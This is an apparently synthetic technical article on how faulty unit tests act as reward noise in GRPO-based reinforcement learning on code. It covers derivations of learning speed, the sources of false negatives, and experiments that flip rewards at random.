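# When tests reject correct programs: false negatives as reward noise in reinforcement learning on code

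## How tests become rewards and how they reject correct programs

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models using scores from an automatic check rather than from a person or a learned model of human preferences. In mathematics, the check usually compares the model's final answer with an answer key. In programming, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. Code that passes earns a reward, and training makes the model more likely to write similar code. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace the name to Tülu 3, a 2024 training recipe, and credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with popularizing the method.

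The method depends on the tests being right. People or other models wrote those tests, and some tests produce false negatives, meaning they reject code that does exactly what the task asked for. A programmer can read and fix a bad test, but a model in training only gets a lower score, and training then makes the correct code less likely the next time.

### From a task to an update

A training task has a specification, which is the task statement and any code supplied with it, and a verifier, which is the program that scores an answer. For code, the verifier is usually a test suite plus the code that compares outputs. Many tasks come from programming contests, where the answer is a complete program that reads an input and prints an output. According to *AutoCode* (2025), the contest judge runs the program on every test input, compares each output with a stored answer, and accepts the program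 only if all of them match within the time and memory limits. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate judging function to decide what counts as a match. By default, this function just compares two strings.

Other tasks come from real software projects. The model receives a snapshot of a project's code and an issue, which is a written report of a bug or a missing feature, and has to edit the code. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes scoring the edit with tests that failed on the original code and must now pass, along with tests that passed before and must still pass. The model never sees the tests, and its reward is 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise.

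Often the reward includes nothing else that could offset a mistake in the tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 50 papers, recommends using test results as the main reward wherever the code can run, and other signals, such as similarity to a known solution, only as supplements.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round of training into four steps. First, the policy (the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over answers) writes several complete answers, called rollouts, to the same task. Second, the verifier gives each rollout a reward. Third, the algorithm turns the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the others. Fourth, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make rollouts with positive advantages more probable and those with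 negative advantages less probable.

The usual formula for the third step belongs to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematics. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well the policy ought to do. GRPO does without that network and uses the group's own average. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

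$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If three programs in a group of eight are correct and the tests classify all eight accurately, the rewards are three 1s and five 0s. Their mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and their standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each correct program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so in a group with both passing and failing programs, a reward of 0 pushes a program's probability down.

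The update itself, in the simplified form that Rad and colleagues use, is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, η is the step size, and π_θ(y_i | x) is the probability the policy assigns to rollout y_i on task x. The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes the rollout more probable. The advantage's sign determines whether the weights move in that direction or the opposite one, and its size scales how far they move. Full GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the policy and penalizes drift from a reference model. In the version that scores only final outcomes, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, so an update reinforces or discourages the program and the reasoning that led to it together.

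Some recipes use rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, but the advantages are identical because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. If all eight programs pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient. According to Gupta and Joshi, such groups are common even with a correct verifier, and a GRPO variant called DAPO discards them. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

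### Correct programs and accepted programs

An invented example shows how a verdict can be wrong. The task reads: "Given two lists of integers, return a list of the values that occur in both, each value once." It doesn't specify the order of the result. The only test calls the function on [3, 1, 2] and [2, 3] and accepts only [3, 2]. The policy writes two programs.

```python
# Program A
def shared(a, b):
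    result = []
    for x in a:
        if x in b and x not in result:
            result.append(x)
    return result

# Program B
def shared(a, b):
    return sorted(set(a) & set(b))
```

Program A walks through the first list and returns [3, 2]. Program B sorts its result and returns [2, 3]. Both return each correct value once, so both meet the specification, but the test accepts A and rejects B. In a training group, B gets the same advantage as a program that crashes. The test is over-specified because it requires a detail that the specification neither states nor implies. Sorting the returned list and comparing it with [2, 3] would fix the test.

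The same test also accepts an incorrect program. A program that returns `[x for x in a if x in b]` repeats any value that occurs twice in the first list, which the problem statement forbids. The test's lists contain no repeats, so the program passes.

Program B is a false negative because it meets the specification but the verifier rejects it. The program with the repeats is a false positive, since the verifier accepts it even though it violates the specification. Both errors are defined relative to the specification, and neither could exist if "correct" meant "passes the tests".

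It is not always clear whether a test is faulty. Zhang and colleagues point out that a test demanding the exact wording of a message can be fair for the project it came from but produce a wrong reward for a model that had no way to know the wording. They do not count a test as faulty if the model could have inferred the required detail, such as a naming convention, from the surrounding code. A test can also be right to reject a program that was labelled correct. In one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), a newly generated test lowered the pass rate of solutions labelled correct by about seven percentage points, and manual inspection showed that the test was valid and the solutions had bugs.

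The false-negative rate is the share of correct programs that the verifier rejects. It depends on both the verifier and the programs being tested. If every programmer wrote program A, the example test would have a rate of zero. He and colleagues ran the tests of an older dataset, TACO, on code from several models. In the third of four difficulty bands, the tests rejected about 35% of the correct programs from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and about 25% of those from GPT-4o. The two models solved different problems and wrote different code, and the rate varied with these differences. Rad and colleagues combine this rate with the false-positive rate in the Youden index, which is one minus their sum.

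Training optimises the verifier's reward, which does not exactly match what researchers want. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this reward from the oracle reward, the average reward that an error-free verifier would give to the same answers. In practice, researchers approximate the oracle reward with a verifier they trust more, often one too slow or too expensive to use in training.

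### Where false negatives come from

The main sources differ in which part of the verifier is at fault.

- Wrong expected outputs. Even professionals make this mistake: Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, mention a problem at the 2007 ICPC World Finals, a university programming contest, with an incorrect test. Automatic generation adds invalid inputs. One of their examples asks for a topological order, an ordering of a graph's nodes in which every arrow points forward, for a graph that contains a cycle. No such order exists, so any stored answer is meaningless.
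- One accepted answer where several are valid. A valid graph with n nodes can have up to n! topological orders, and a test that stores one of them and compares strings rejects the rest. By the estimate of Wang and colleagues, about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a large contest site, allow more than one answer.
- Exact text or number formatting. A character-by-character comparison rejects a stray space, or a decimal that differs only in its last digit. Wang and colleagues therefore provide comparison programs that ignore spacing or letter case, and others that tolerate a numerical error of, for instance, one part in a million.
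- Unstated interfaces or messages. In a task from the data-versioning tool DVC, Zhang and colleagues found a hidden test that relies on a private method and a private flag, neither of which the issue names. In another, from the data-analysis library pandas, the issue asks for a deprecation warning without giving its text, and the test requires the project's own sentence word for word.
- Tight time limits. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* includes a problem whose generated inputs were so heavy that most correct solutions timed out. A program that really is slower than the specification allows is not a false negative, so the limit needs some slack. The set-up in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) allows three times the reference solution's running time, with a floor of 10 seconds and a ceiling of 30.
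- Flaky execution. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can itself break. The developers behind the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) audited a sample of early rollouts and found that roughly 16% contained at least one failure due to the sandbox, though not every such failure need have turned a correct answer into a rejected one. *LEGO-RL* (2026) lists graders that need network access and repositories that did not finish building, and treats the latter as setup failures to report, not as zero rewards.
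- Cut-off answers. A model can reach its length limit before it finishes writing. There is then no complete program to judge, so this is not strictly a false negative, but a reward of 0 still pushes down reasoning that may have been sound. Gupta and Joshi class the penalty as reward noise. Wang and colleagues filtered overlong answers out of their training for the same reason.

### Which correct programs the tests reject

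The effect on training depends more on which correct programs the tests reject, and whether they reject the same ones on every run, than on why they reject them.

Suppose the expected output in the example test were mistyped as [3, 1]. The test would then reject every correct program. In a typical group, all the rewards would be 0, and so would all the advantages. Zhang and colleagues describe such a task as using up computation without producing a gradient. The exception is a group in which a wrong program happens to return [3, 1], because only that program would be rewarded.

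With the original expected output, [3, 2], the test rejects program B on every run and accepts program A on every run, though both are correct. Egashira and colleagues call this kind of error systematic, because the wrong verdict depends on the task and the answer. When a group contains programs of both kinds, correct programs receive different rewards, and the update favours those that match the test. The policy can then drift towards code that preserves the order of the first list, which lowers the false-negative rate during training even though the test hasn't changed.

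Suppose instead that the test is sound but the sandbox stalls on one run in ten. The verifier then rejects A and B equally often, and a second run would usually reverse the verdict. This error is random, meaning that every correct program has the same chance of being rejected, whatever the task. The policy cannot learn to avoid such errors because nothing in the code predicts them, and their rate stays constant throughout training.

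Real faults can fall between these cases. An overloaded machine times out slow correct programs more often than fast ones, so its errors are only partly random. If the example task used strings instead of integers, a program that returns `list(set(a) & set(b))` would pass on some runs and fail on others, because by default Python may order a set of strings differently from one run to the next. Program A would still pass every time.

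The standard safeguard is to run the tests on the reference solution supplied with the task. Collections of repository tasks typically also check that the tests fail on the original code. Running the reference exposes the mistyped [3, 1], and repeated runs expose much of the flakiness. The check cannot expose a test that accepts the reference but consistently rejects other correct programs, because it tries only one correct program. If program A is the reference solution, the example test passes the check, and the result gives no sign that B would fail. Zhang and colleagues write that the check "shows that the reward is attainable", but it does not show whether every correct fix attains it.

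The reference solution passing is also weak evidence that the tests are sound. Test generators commonly run the reference on their inputs and store its outputs as the expected ones, so the reference is guaranteed to pass. In repository tasks, the tests come from the same code change as the reference fix and may use names that the fix introduced. The DVC test accepts the reference, which has the private method, but a model working from the issue is unlikely to guess that method. Such a task can give the policy the same reward as one whose tests reject everything, even though the reference passes.

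Finding a consistent false negative takes a second correct program that differs from the reference in the relevant detail. Using several reference solutions helps somewhat. He and colleagues run up to eight human-written solutions per contest problem and require two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs, but two solutions that share an unstated convention will also agree. Without a second program, it is natural to blame the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which presents a benchmark on reviving old software with coding agents, reports 28 defects in its verifiers, 24 of them false negatives. The developers had at first blamed the model in all but one case.

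## What the mathematics of group-based training predicts

In a group of eight programs, four of them correct, an accurate verifier gives four rewards of 1 and four of 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives each correct program an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If the tests reject two of the correct programs, the rewards become two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The two accepted programs then get an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and the six rejected programs get about −0.58 each, even though two of them are correct.

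The update therefore makes two correct programs less likely. But the average advantage of correct programs is still higher, at (2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58)/4, or about +0.58, compared with −0.58 for the wrong ones. The gap between the two averages has shrunk from 2 to about 1.15.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if the verifier accepts k of G programs, the update equals the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G, times the difference between the average gradient of the accepted programs and that of the rejected ones. In the example, false negatives lower the standard deviation only from 0.5 to 0.433. Most of the loss comes from the smaller difference between the average gradients, because a third of the rejected programs are actually correct. If all correct programs had one gradient and all wrong programs another, the difference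 would shrink to two-thirds of its length. The update would then be 0.433 × 2/3, or about 0.29, which is 58% of what an accurate verifier produces.

### From error rates to a learning equation

It is hard to predict a whole training run from one group. In January 2026, Rad and colleagues derived an equation for how accuracy on a single task changes over many updates. They assume that errors are random, each update is small, and groups are large enough to replace samples with averages. Let p be the probability that the policy writes a wrong program, δ_FN the false-negative rate and δ_FP the false-positive rate.

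The derivation starts from the expected reward, which is also the pass rate. Correct programs, a share 1 − p of the total, pass with probability 1 − δ_FN, and wrong ones pass with probability δ_FP:

$$q(p) = (1-p)(1-\delta_{FN}) + p\,\delta_{FP} = (1-\delta_{FN}) - Jp, \qquad J = 1-\delta_{FN}-\delta_{FP}$$

J is the Youden index. Here it has a simple meaning: it is how much more often a correct program passes than a wrong one. Since rewards are 0 or 1, their standard deviation is

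$$\sigma(p) = \sqrt{q(p)\,(1-q(p))}$$

Subtracting the mean reward from each class's own average and dividing by σ gives the average advantages:

$$\text{correct: } \frac{(1-\delta_{FN})-q}{\sigma} = \frac{Jp}{\sigma(p)}, \qquad \text{wrong: } \frac{\delta_{FP}-q}{\sigma} = -\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma(p)}$$

The gap between them is J/σ(p).

The last step turns this gap into a change in p. Rad and colleagues reduce the policy to a choice between "correct" and "wrong" governed by one adjustable number z, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The average update moves z by an amount proportional to p(1 − p) times the gap, in the direction that makes wrong answers rarer when J is positive. A small change in z in turn changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

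$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where t counts updates and η is the step size. With an accurate verifier, the speed reduces to η[p(1 − p)]^(3/2), which is greatest when the policy solves the task half the time. GRPO's limit on the size of each policy change does not alter the equation to first order, because small steps rarely reach the limit.

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive between p = 0 and p = 1, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, p falls towards 0 and the policy learns the task. If J is zero, correct and wrong programs pass equally often and p doesn't change on average, although random sampling in finite groups still moves the policy. If J is negative, wrong programs pass more often than correct ones and p rises towards 1. Rad and colleagues describe the case of positive J as "rate, not fate", meaning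 that errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

False negatives cannot make J negative on their own. With no false positives, J is 1 − δ_FN, which reaches zero only if the tests reject every correct program. In this theory, a verifier whose only errors are false negatives can slow or stop learning but cannot reverse it. However, the more correct programs a verifier rejects, the fewer wrong ones it can accept before learning reverses. If it rejects 70% of correct programs, J turns negative once it accepts more than 30% of wrong ones.

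The equation describes a single task, and an average over a dataset can hide differences between tasks. Suppose tests reject 30% of correct programs overall. If the rate is 30% on every task, J is 0.7 everywhere and the policy learns all of them more slowly. If the tests instead reject every program on 30% of the tasks and are accurate on the rest, J is 0 on the faulty tasks and 1 on the others. The policy then gets no signal from the faulty tasks and learns the others at full speed.

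### The cost of false negatives grows with accuracy

The gap depends on σ as well as J, and false negatives change both. The table shows the gap for a verifier that rejects 30% of correct programs at random and accepts no wrong ones, so J is 0.7 throughout.

| Accuracy of the policy | Gap, accurate verifier | Gap, 30% false negatives | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 2.74 | 82% |
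| 50% | 2.00 | 1.47 | 73% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.45 | 43% |

At 10% accuracy, few programs pass even with an accurate verifier. False negatives make passing rarer still, which lowers the standard deviation, and dividing by a smaller number makes up for part of the loss. At 90% accuracy, false negatives raise the standard deviation, so dividing by it adds to the loss. An accurate verifier would fail only one program in ten, and GRPO would give that program a large negative advantage. With 30% false negatives, 37% of programs fail and most of those are correct, so GRPO gives a wrong program a smaller negative advantage, the same one it gives the rejected correct programs.

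Because of the same effect, false negatives and false positives can do different amounts of harm at the same J, depending on the policy's accuracy. Suppose J is 0.3 and accuracy is 12.8%, the starting accuracy in Rad and colleagues' training runs. If all the errors are false negatives, the pass rate is 3.8% and the gap is about 1.56. If they are all false positives, the pass rate is 74% and the gap is about 0.68. The two gaps are equal at 50% accuracy, and above that false negatives do more harm.

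Late in training the difference becomes one of kind. Without false negatives, σ shrinks towards zero as the policy approaches perfection, and the equation gives

$$p(t) \approx \frac{4}{\eta^2 J\,t^2}$$

With false negatives, σ settles at √(δ_FN(1 − δ_FN)), because the tests keep failing a fixed share of programs however good the policy gets. The error then falls only as

$$p(t) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\delta_{FN}(1-\delta_{FN})}}{\eta J\,t}$$

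Cutting the remaining error to a tenth of its value requires a run about 3.2 times as long in the first case and 10 times as long in the second. False positives do not have this effect, because a verifier that accepts every correct program rejects almost nothing once almost every program is correct.

At J = 0.3, the model trained by Rad and colleagues ended slightly more accurate with false negatives than with false positives. The gap at low accuracy explains this better than these two rates, which they cite, because their model never got beyond about 21% accuracy and the late rates favour false positives.

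### Time does not simply scale with 1/J

Rad and colleagues also estimate that at J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps to follow the same path. (Their printed formula has the speed ratio proportional to 1/J, which would make noisy training faster, so the intended ratio must be J.) The estimate would be exact if the advantage were only the reward minus the group's mean, as in Dr. GRPO, because the gap would then equal J at every accuracy. Gupta and Joshi also note that dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor.

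For standard GRPO, this factor is large enough to matter. With false negatives alone, the speed relative to an accurate verifier is

$$\sqrt{\frac{J\,(1-a)}{1-aJ}}$$

where a is the policy's accuracy. It starts near √J when accuracy is low and falls to zero as accuracy approaches 100%. It equals J at only one point, a = 1/(1 + J), which is about 67% accuracy when J is 0.5. Integrating the learning equation over three stretches of training at J = 0.5 gives these slowdowns, where the shortcut predicts 2 in every cell:

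| Accuracy rises from | All errors false negatives | All errors false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% to 50% | 1.6 times as long | 2.3 times as long |
| 50% to 90% | 2.4 times as long | 1.5 times as long |
| 90% to 99% | 6.6 times as long | 1.4 times as long |

False negatives could therefore look almost harmless in a short run on hard tasks, but the same error rate would do far more harm in a run meant to take a policy from good to nearly perfect.

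### A KL penalty makes the endpoint depend on the errors

"Rate, not fate" also requires that nothing except the reward acts on the policy. Many recipes add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty pulls the policy back towards a reference model, usually the one training started from. In Rad and colleagues' equation it adds the term

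$$-\beta\,p(1-p)\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p_{ref}}{1-p_{ref}}\right)$$

where β is the strength of the penalty and p_ref is the reference model's probability of a wrong answer. The pull grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Training settles where the pull cancels the push from the rewards, and false negatives weaken that push.

Suppose the reference model is 12.8% accurate and η is ten times β. At the balance point, accuracy is about 85% with an accurate verifier, 72% with 30% false negatives and 53% with 70%. More training would not close these gaps. The final accuracy depends on the type of error as well as on J. If J is 0.7 because of false positives instead, accuracy settles at about 79% rather than 72%. At J = 0 the policy stays at the reference model's accuracy, and at negative J it gets worse, though the penalty prevents total collapse.

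### Groups that carry no gradient

Real groups often hold eight or sixteen programs, not the large number the averaged equation assumes. A small group may contain no accepted program at all, and then every advantage is zero. If the pass rate is q and the rollouts are independent, the probability that all G rewards agree is

$$q^G + (1-q)^G$$

a formula that both Bay and Yearick and *Where Groups Split* (2026) derive.

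For the policy with 12.8% accuracy, an accurate verifier gives mixed rewards in about 67% of groups of eight rollouts. If the tests reject 70% of correct programs at random, the pass rate drops to 3.8% and only about 27% of groups are mixed. Restoring the 67% share would take 28 rollouts per task instead of eight.

The averaged equation omits this loss and puts the expected update on this task at 52% of the clean value. Bay and Yearick give the exact expected update for a finite group, and applying their formula to the noisy pass rate lowers this to about 33% for groups of eight. They also calculate that a task with a 5% pass rate yields only 54% of its large-group update in groups of eight, and needs 69 rollouts to yield 95%. False negatives push observed pass rates down into this range even when the policy can solve the tasks fairly often.

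*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) defines a threshold pass rate below which most groups carry no gradient. For groups of eight, the threshold is about 8.3%. With an accurate verifier, the pass rate equals the policy's accuracy. If the tests reject 70% of correct programs, the policy has to be about 28% accurate before half of its groups carry a gradient.

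Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with records of how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved each one, to measure how often groups are unanimous even without verifier errors. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would produce no gradient on average. With groups of 64, 17% would still produce none, largely because the model had solved some problems on every recorded attempt and others on none.

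At high accuracy, false negatives have the opposite effect and create mixed groups. A policy with 90% accuracy gets all eight programs in a group right about 43% of the time. An accurate verifier gives such a group no gradient, which is harmless. If the tests reject one of the eight, the seven accepted programs get +0.38 each and the rejected one gets −2.65, a much larger penalty than the −0.58 in the opening example. Random errors like this don't favour any correct program over another in the long run, but each one adds noise to the update.

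The analysis above assumes that verifier errors within a group are independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested this assumption on 24,998 groups of eight mathematics answers from a small Qwen model and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. One likely reason is that answers to the same question tend to take the same form, such as a fraction or an interval, so a rule that mishandles one will mishandle the others. Between 65% and 67% of the groups had unanimous rewards, while the formula above predicts about 10% from the overall pass rate. Much of that difference could come from a mixture of easy and hard questions, which would produce unanimous groups even with a perfect verifier. Xin does not separate the effect of question difficulty from that of correlated errors, and the data contain no code.

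### Tests that always reject the same kind of program

The equations so far assume that every correct program has the same chance of being accepted. An over-specified test breaks this assumption. What follows is a worked illustration with invented numbers, based on the earlier test that accepts programs keeping the first list's order and rejects programs that sort. Suppose that the policy writes:

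- order-preserving programs, correct and accepted, 5% of the time;
- sorting programs, correct and rejected, 45% of the time;
- wrong programs, all rejected, 50% of the time.

Half of the programs are correct, and the test rejects nine-tenths of those, so the false-negative rate is 90% and J is 0.1. The pass rate is 5%, and the standard deviation is about 0.218. In a large group, an order-preserving program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.05)/0.218, about +4.36. A sorting program and a wrong program both get −0.05/0.218, about −0.23, because they have the same reward and GRPO uses no other information about them.

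The average advantage over all correct programs is +0.23, the same as if the test rejected 90% of correct programs at random. J is also the same in both cases. But if rejection were random, each sorting program would have an average advantage of +0.23 and would become more common.

Rad and colleagues derive an update rule for a KL penalty that limits each step. The rule multiplies each program's probability by e^(ηA), where A is the program's advantage, and rescales the results to add up to one. In the example, sorting programs and wrong programs always have the same advantage, so their probabilities shrink by the same factor and stay in the ratio of 9 to 10.

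| Order-preserving | Sorting | Wrong | True accuracy | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 38% | 42% | 58% | 65% |
| 50% | 24% | 26% | 74% | 32% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

The false-negative rate falls from 90% to 5% because the policy has stopped writing the programs that the test rejects. Egashira and colleagues found this pattern in controlled training on arithmetic. With random errors, the rate would have stayed at 90%, and the slow 1/t decline would have continued to the end. A systematic fault can therefore reduce long-run accuracy less than a random one with the same initial rate, but the policy loses a correct way of solving the task.

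Loss of variety alone does not show that a test is faulty. When Rad and colleagues extend their model to several kinds of correct answer, the most common kind crowds out the others even if the verifier is accurate, because GRPO samples and therefore reinforces it more often. In the example, an accurate verifier or a randomly failing one would favour sorting, which starts out nine times as common. The faulty test can be identified because it shifts the model towards a style that was rare at the start.

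Systematic rejection also makes a positive J a less reliable sign of rising accuracy. For example, the wrong programs could be split into ten different mistakes, each with a probability of 5%. In the equation that Rad and colleagues derive for GRPO without a KL penalty, the push on each kind of program is proportional to how often the policy writes it, so sorting, at 45%, is pushed down much more strongly than any single mistake. Some of the probability it loses goes to wrong programs. Although J stays positive throughout, true accuracy falls from 50% to about 47% while the pass rate more than doubles, and accuracy recovers only as order-preserving programs take over.

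These equations treat each answer as a separate item, but a real model's programs share weights and often share reasoning, so rewarding or penalizing one correct style may shift the probability of another in the same direction. The averaged analysis of random errors has no counterpart yet for errors that depend on the response and that a policy can exploit, which Gupta and Joshi list as an open problem.

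Regardless of those details, the policy can learn to preserve order only if it already does so occasionally. At a rate of 5%, about a third of groups of eight contain an accepted program. At 0.1%, fewer than one group in a hundred does, and training may end before the accepted style becomes more common. At zero, the rewards give the policy nothing to learn from, and the training log looks the same as it would for a task the model cannot solve, even though half of the policy's programs are correct.

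## Experiments that flip rewards at random

Researchers have tested the theory of random errors by adding errors on purpose. They run every program against tests they trust, then flip some of the verdicts at random before using them as rewards. For comparison, they train a second model on the unchanged verdicts, then score both models with the trusted tests.

Flipping rewards at random isolates the effect of the errors. The runs with and without flips use the same model, problems and algorithm, and the researchers know exactly how many verdicts are wrong. With naturally faulty tests, the error rate is usually unknown, and the affected problems may also be harder or more vaguely worded than the rest.

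If the trusted tests consistently reject some correct program, however, both runs train on that mistake and the final evaluation repeats it, so the comparison cannot reveal it. The flips are also random, so every program that passes the trusted tests is equally likely to be rejected. These experiments can measure the effect of a sandbox that sometimes stalls, but they don't reproduce an over-specified test.

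### Flipping each program's verdict separately

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps, or two passes through the problems. They used groups of eight rollouts and no KL penalty. They flipped each rollout's verdict independently, with separate rates for correct and wrong programs, and ran every setting five times. They measured pass@1, the share of 594 validation problems that the model solves on its first attempt, which was 12.8% before training.

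The table's last column gives the predicted initial speed of learning as a share of the speed with clean rewards. The prediction applies Bay and Yearick's finite-group formula at the starting accuracy and treats every problem as equally hard.

| False negatives | False positives | J | Final pass@1 | Gain as share of clean gain | Predicted speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | 100% | 100% |
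| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% | 73% | 61% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% | 40% | 33% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% | 23% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | 8% | 0% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% | −158% | −8% |

When J is positive, the prediction ranks the improvements correctly and is fairly close on their sizes. Training with a verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs still produced two-fifths of the improvement seen with noise-free rewards.

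At J = 0.3, false negatives did less damage than false positives, but the difference was small, at 1.3 percentage points, or about eight validation problems. This ordering matches the prediction for a policy that still writes mostly wrong programs, not the prediction for the late-training rates that Rad and colleagues cite. The result gives no reason to expect false negatives to do less damage in a model that already solves most of its tasks.

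In the last row, where J = −0.1, the formula correctly predicts a decline, but it predicts a slow one, and the model lost almost all of its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that the length limit may have contributed, because a failing model may write longer answers and their software gives zero reward to any answer over the limit. Those zeros add unplanned false negatives, which lower J further.

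The runs also don't prove that noise with positive J changes only how fast a model learns and not the accuracy it eventually reaches ("rate, not fate"). Accuracy was still rising in every such setting when training stopped, which is consistent with all of them eventually reaching the same level but doesn't show that they would.

### Flipping verdicts together

Real errors often affect several verdicts at once. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) varied how many verdicts an error affects. They trained on 374 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three tests each, and validated on 90. The policy wrote 16 programs for each problem, and the results formed a table with one row per program and one column per test. Each program's reward was the share of tests it passed.

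They flipped entries of this table in four ways:

- each cell separately;
- all of one program's results together (a row);
- one test's results for every program together (a column);
- the whole table at once.

At a rate of 10%, all four methods produce false-negative and false-positive rates of 10% each, so J is 0.8. The next table gives the score at the last common checkpoint, measured with the real tests, and the number of training runs it is based on.

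| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean) | 0.884 (4 runs) | 0.884 (3 runs) |
| Whole table | 0.883 (6 runs) | 0.895 (3 runs) |
| One test, all programs | 0.881 (2 runs) | 0.869 (1 run) |
| One program, all tests | 0.863 (2 runs) | 0.835 (1 run) |
| Single cells | 0.852 (2 runs) | 0.864 (1 run) |

Reward flips shared by the whole group lowered final scores less than flips applied to each program separately. This was true for both models, but several of these figures come from one or two runs, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

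Plesner and colleagues repeated the whole-table flips at several rates with Qwen3 8B. They averaged two fixed evaluations late in training to avoid picking each run's luckiest checkpoint.

| Groups flipped | Runs | Late score | Difference from clean, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | | |
| 5% | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
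| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

At noise rates up to 20%, the average loss is below one point, but the intervals include losses of about three points, and of more than four at the 5% rate. The intervals cover only variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, so a different set of problems would add more uncertainty. Other papers, including *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), cite an earlier version of this work for the claim that RLVR tolerates 15% noise with little loss. The revised version says that its results establish no general threshold.

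The share of programs that pass all three tests followed a similar pattern. The best pass@1 was 0.814 in clean training, 0.810 with 30% of rewards flipped and 0.756 with 40% flipped. But when the model got 16 attempts per problem, its best score at 40% equalled the clean one, so it could still solve as many problems, only less reliably.

### Why flipping a whole group costs so little

When a whole table flips, every reward r becomes 1 − r. The group's mean also changes from m to 1 − m, so each program's distance from the mean keeps its size and reverses its sign:

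$$(1-r_i)-(1-m) = -(r_i-m)$$

The standard deviation does not change. Every advantage A therefore becomes −A. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}[A'_i] = (1-p)A_i + p(-A_i) = (1-2p)A_i$$

At p = 0.2, one group in five pushes the policy in exactly the wrong direction at full strength, while the other four push it in the right direction, so the average update is 60% as large as it would be without flipped rewards. At p = 0.5, the right and wrong updates cancel out on average.

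The factor 1 − 2p is also J, since both error rates equal p. All four ways of flipping have the same J, but they do not all give the same expected advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards it receives. For example, if a policy is 90% accurate on a task with pass-or-fail rewards and p is 10%, whole-group flips in large groups leave 80% of the noise-free gap in expected advantage between correct and wrong programs. Independent flips leave about 62%, because they also raise the standard deviation.

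The difference is clearest in a group of 16 correct programs. An accurate verifier gives them equal rewards, so there is no gradient. Flipping the whole table of test results, or one test's results for every program, lowers all the rewards equally, so there is still no gradient. But if all of a program's results flip together, independently of the other programs, at a rate of 10%, about 81% of such groups get unequal rewards. If each test result flips independently, more than 99% do. A lone rejected program then gets a large penalty, although its code is as good as the others'. As a policy improves, more of its groups contain only correct programs, which may be why separate flips did more harm. Plesner and colleagues make the general point about normalization but don't claim that it proves the cause.

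The factor 1 − 2p describes the average update from one fixed group. Because GRPO limits policy changes, this scaling is no longer exact once the policy has moved away from the version that generated the programs. Adam, the optimizer in these runs, also rescales gradients by their recent size, so a 60% smaller average gradient doesn't necessarily make training 60% slower.

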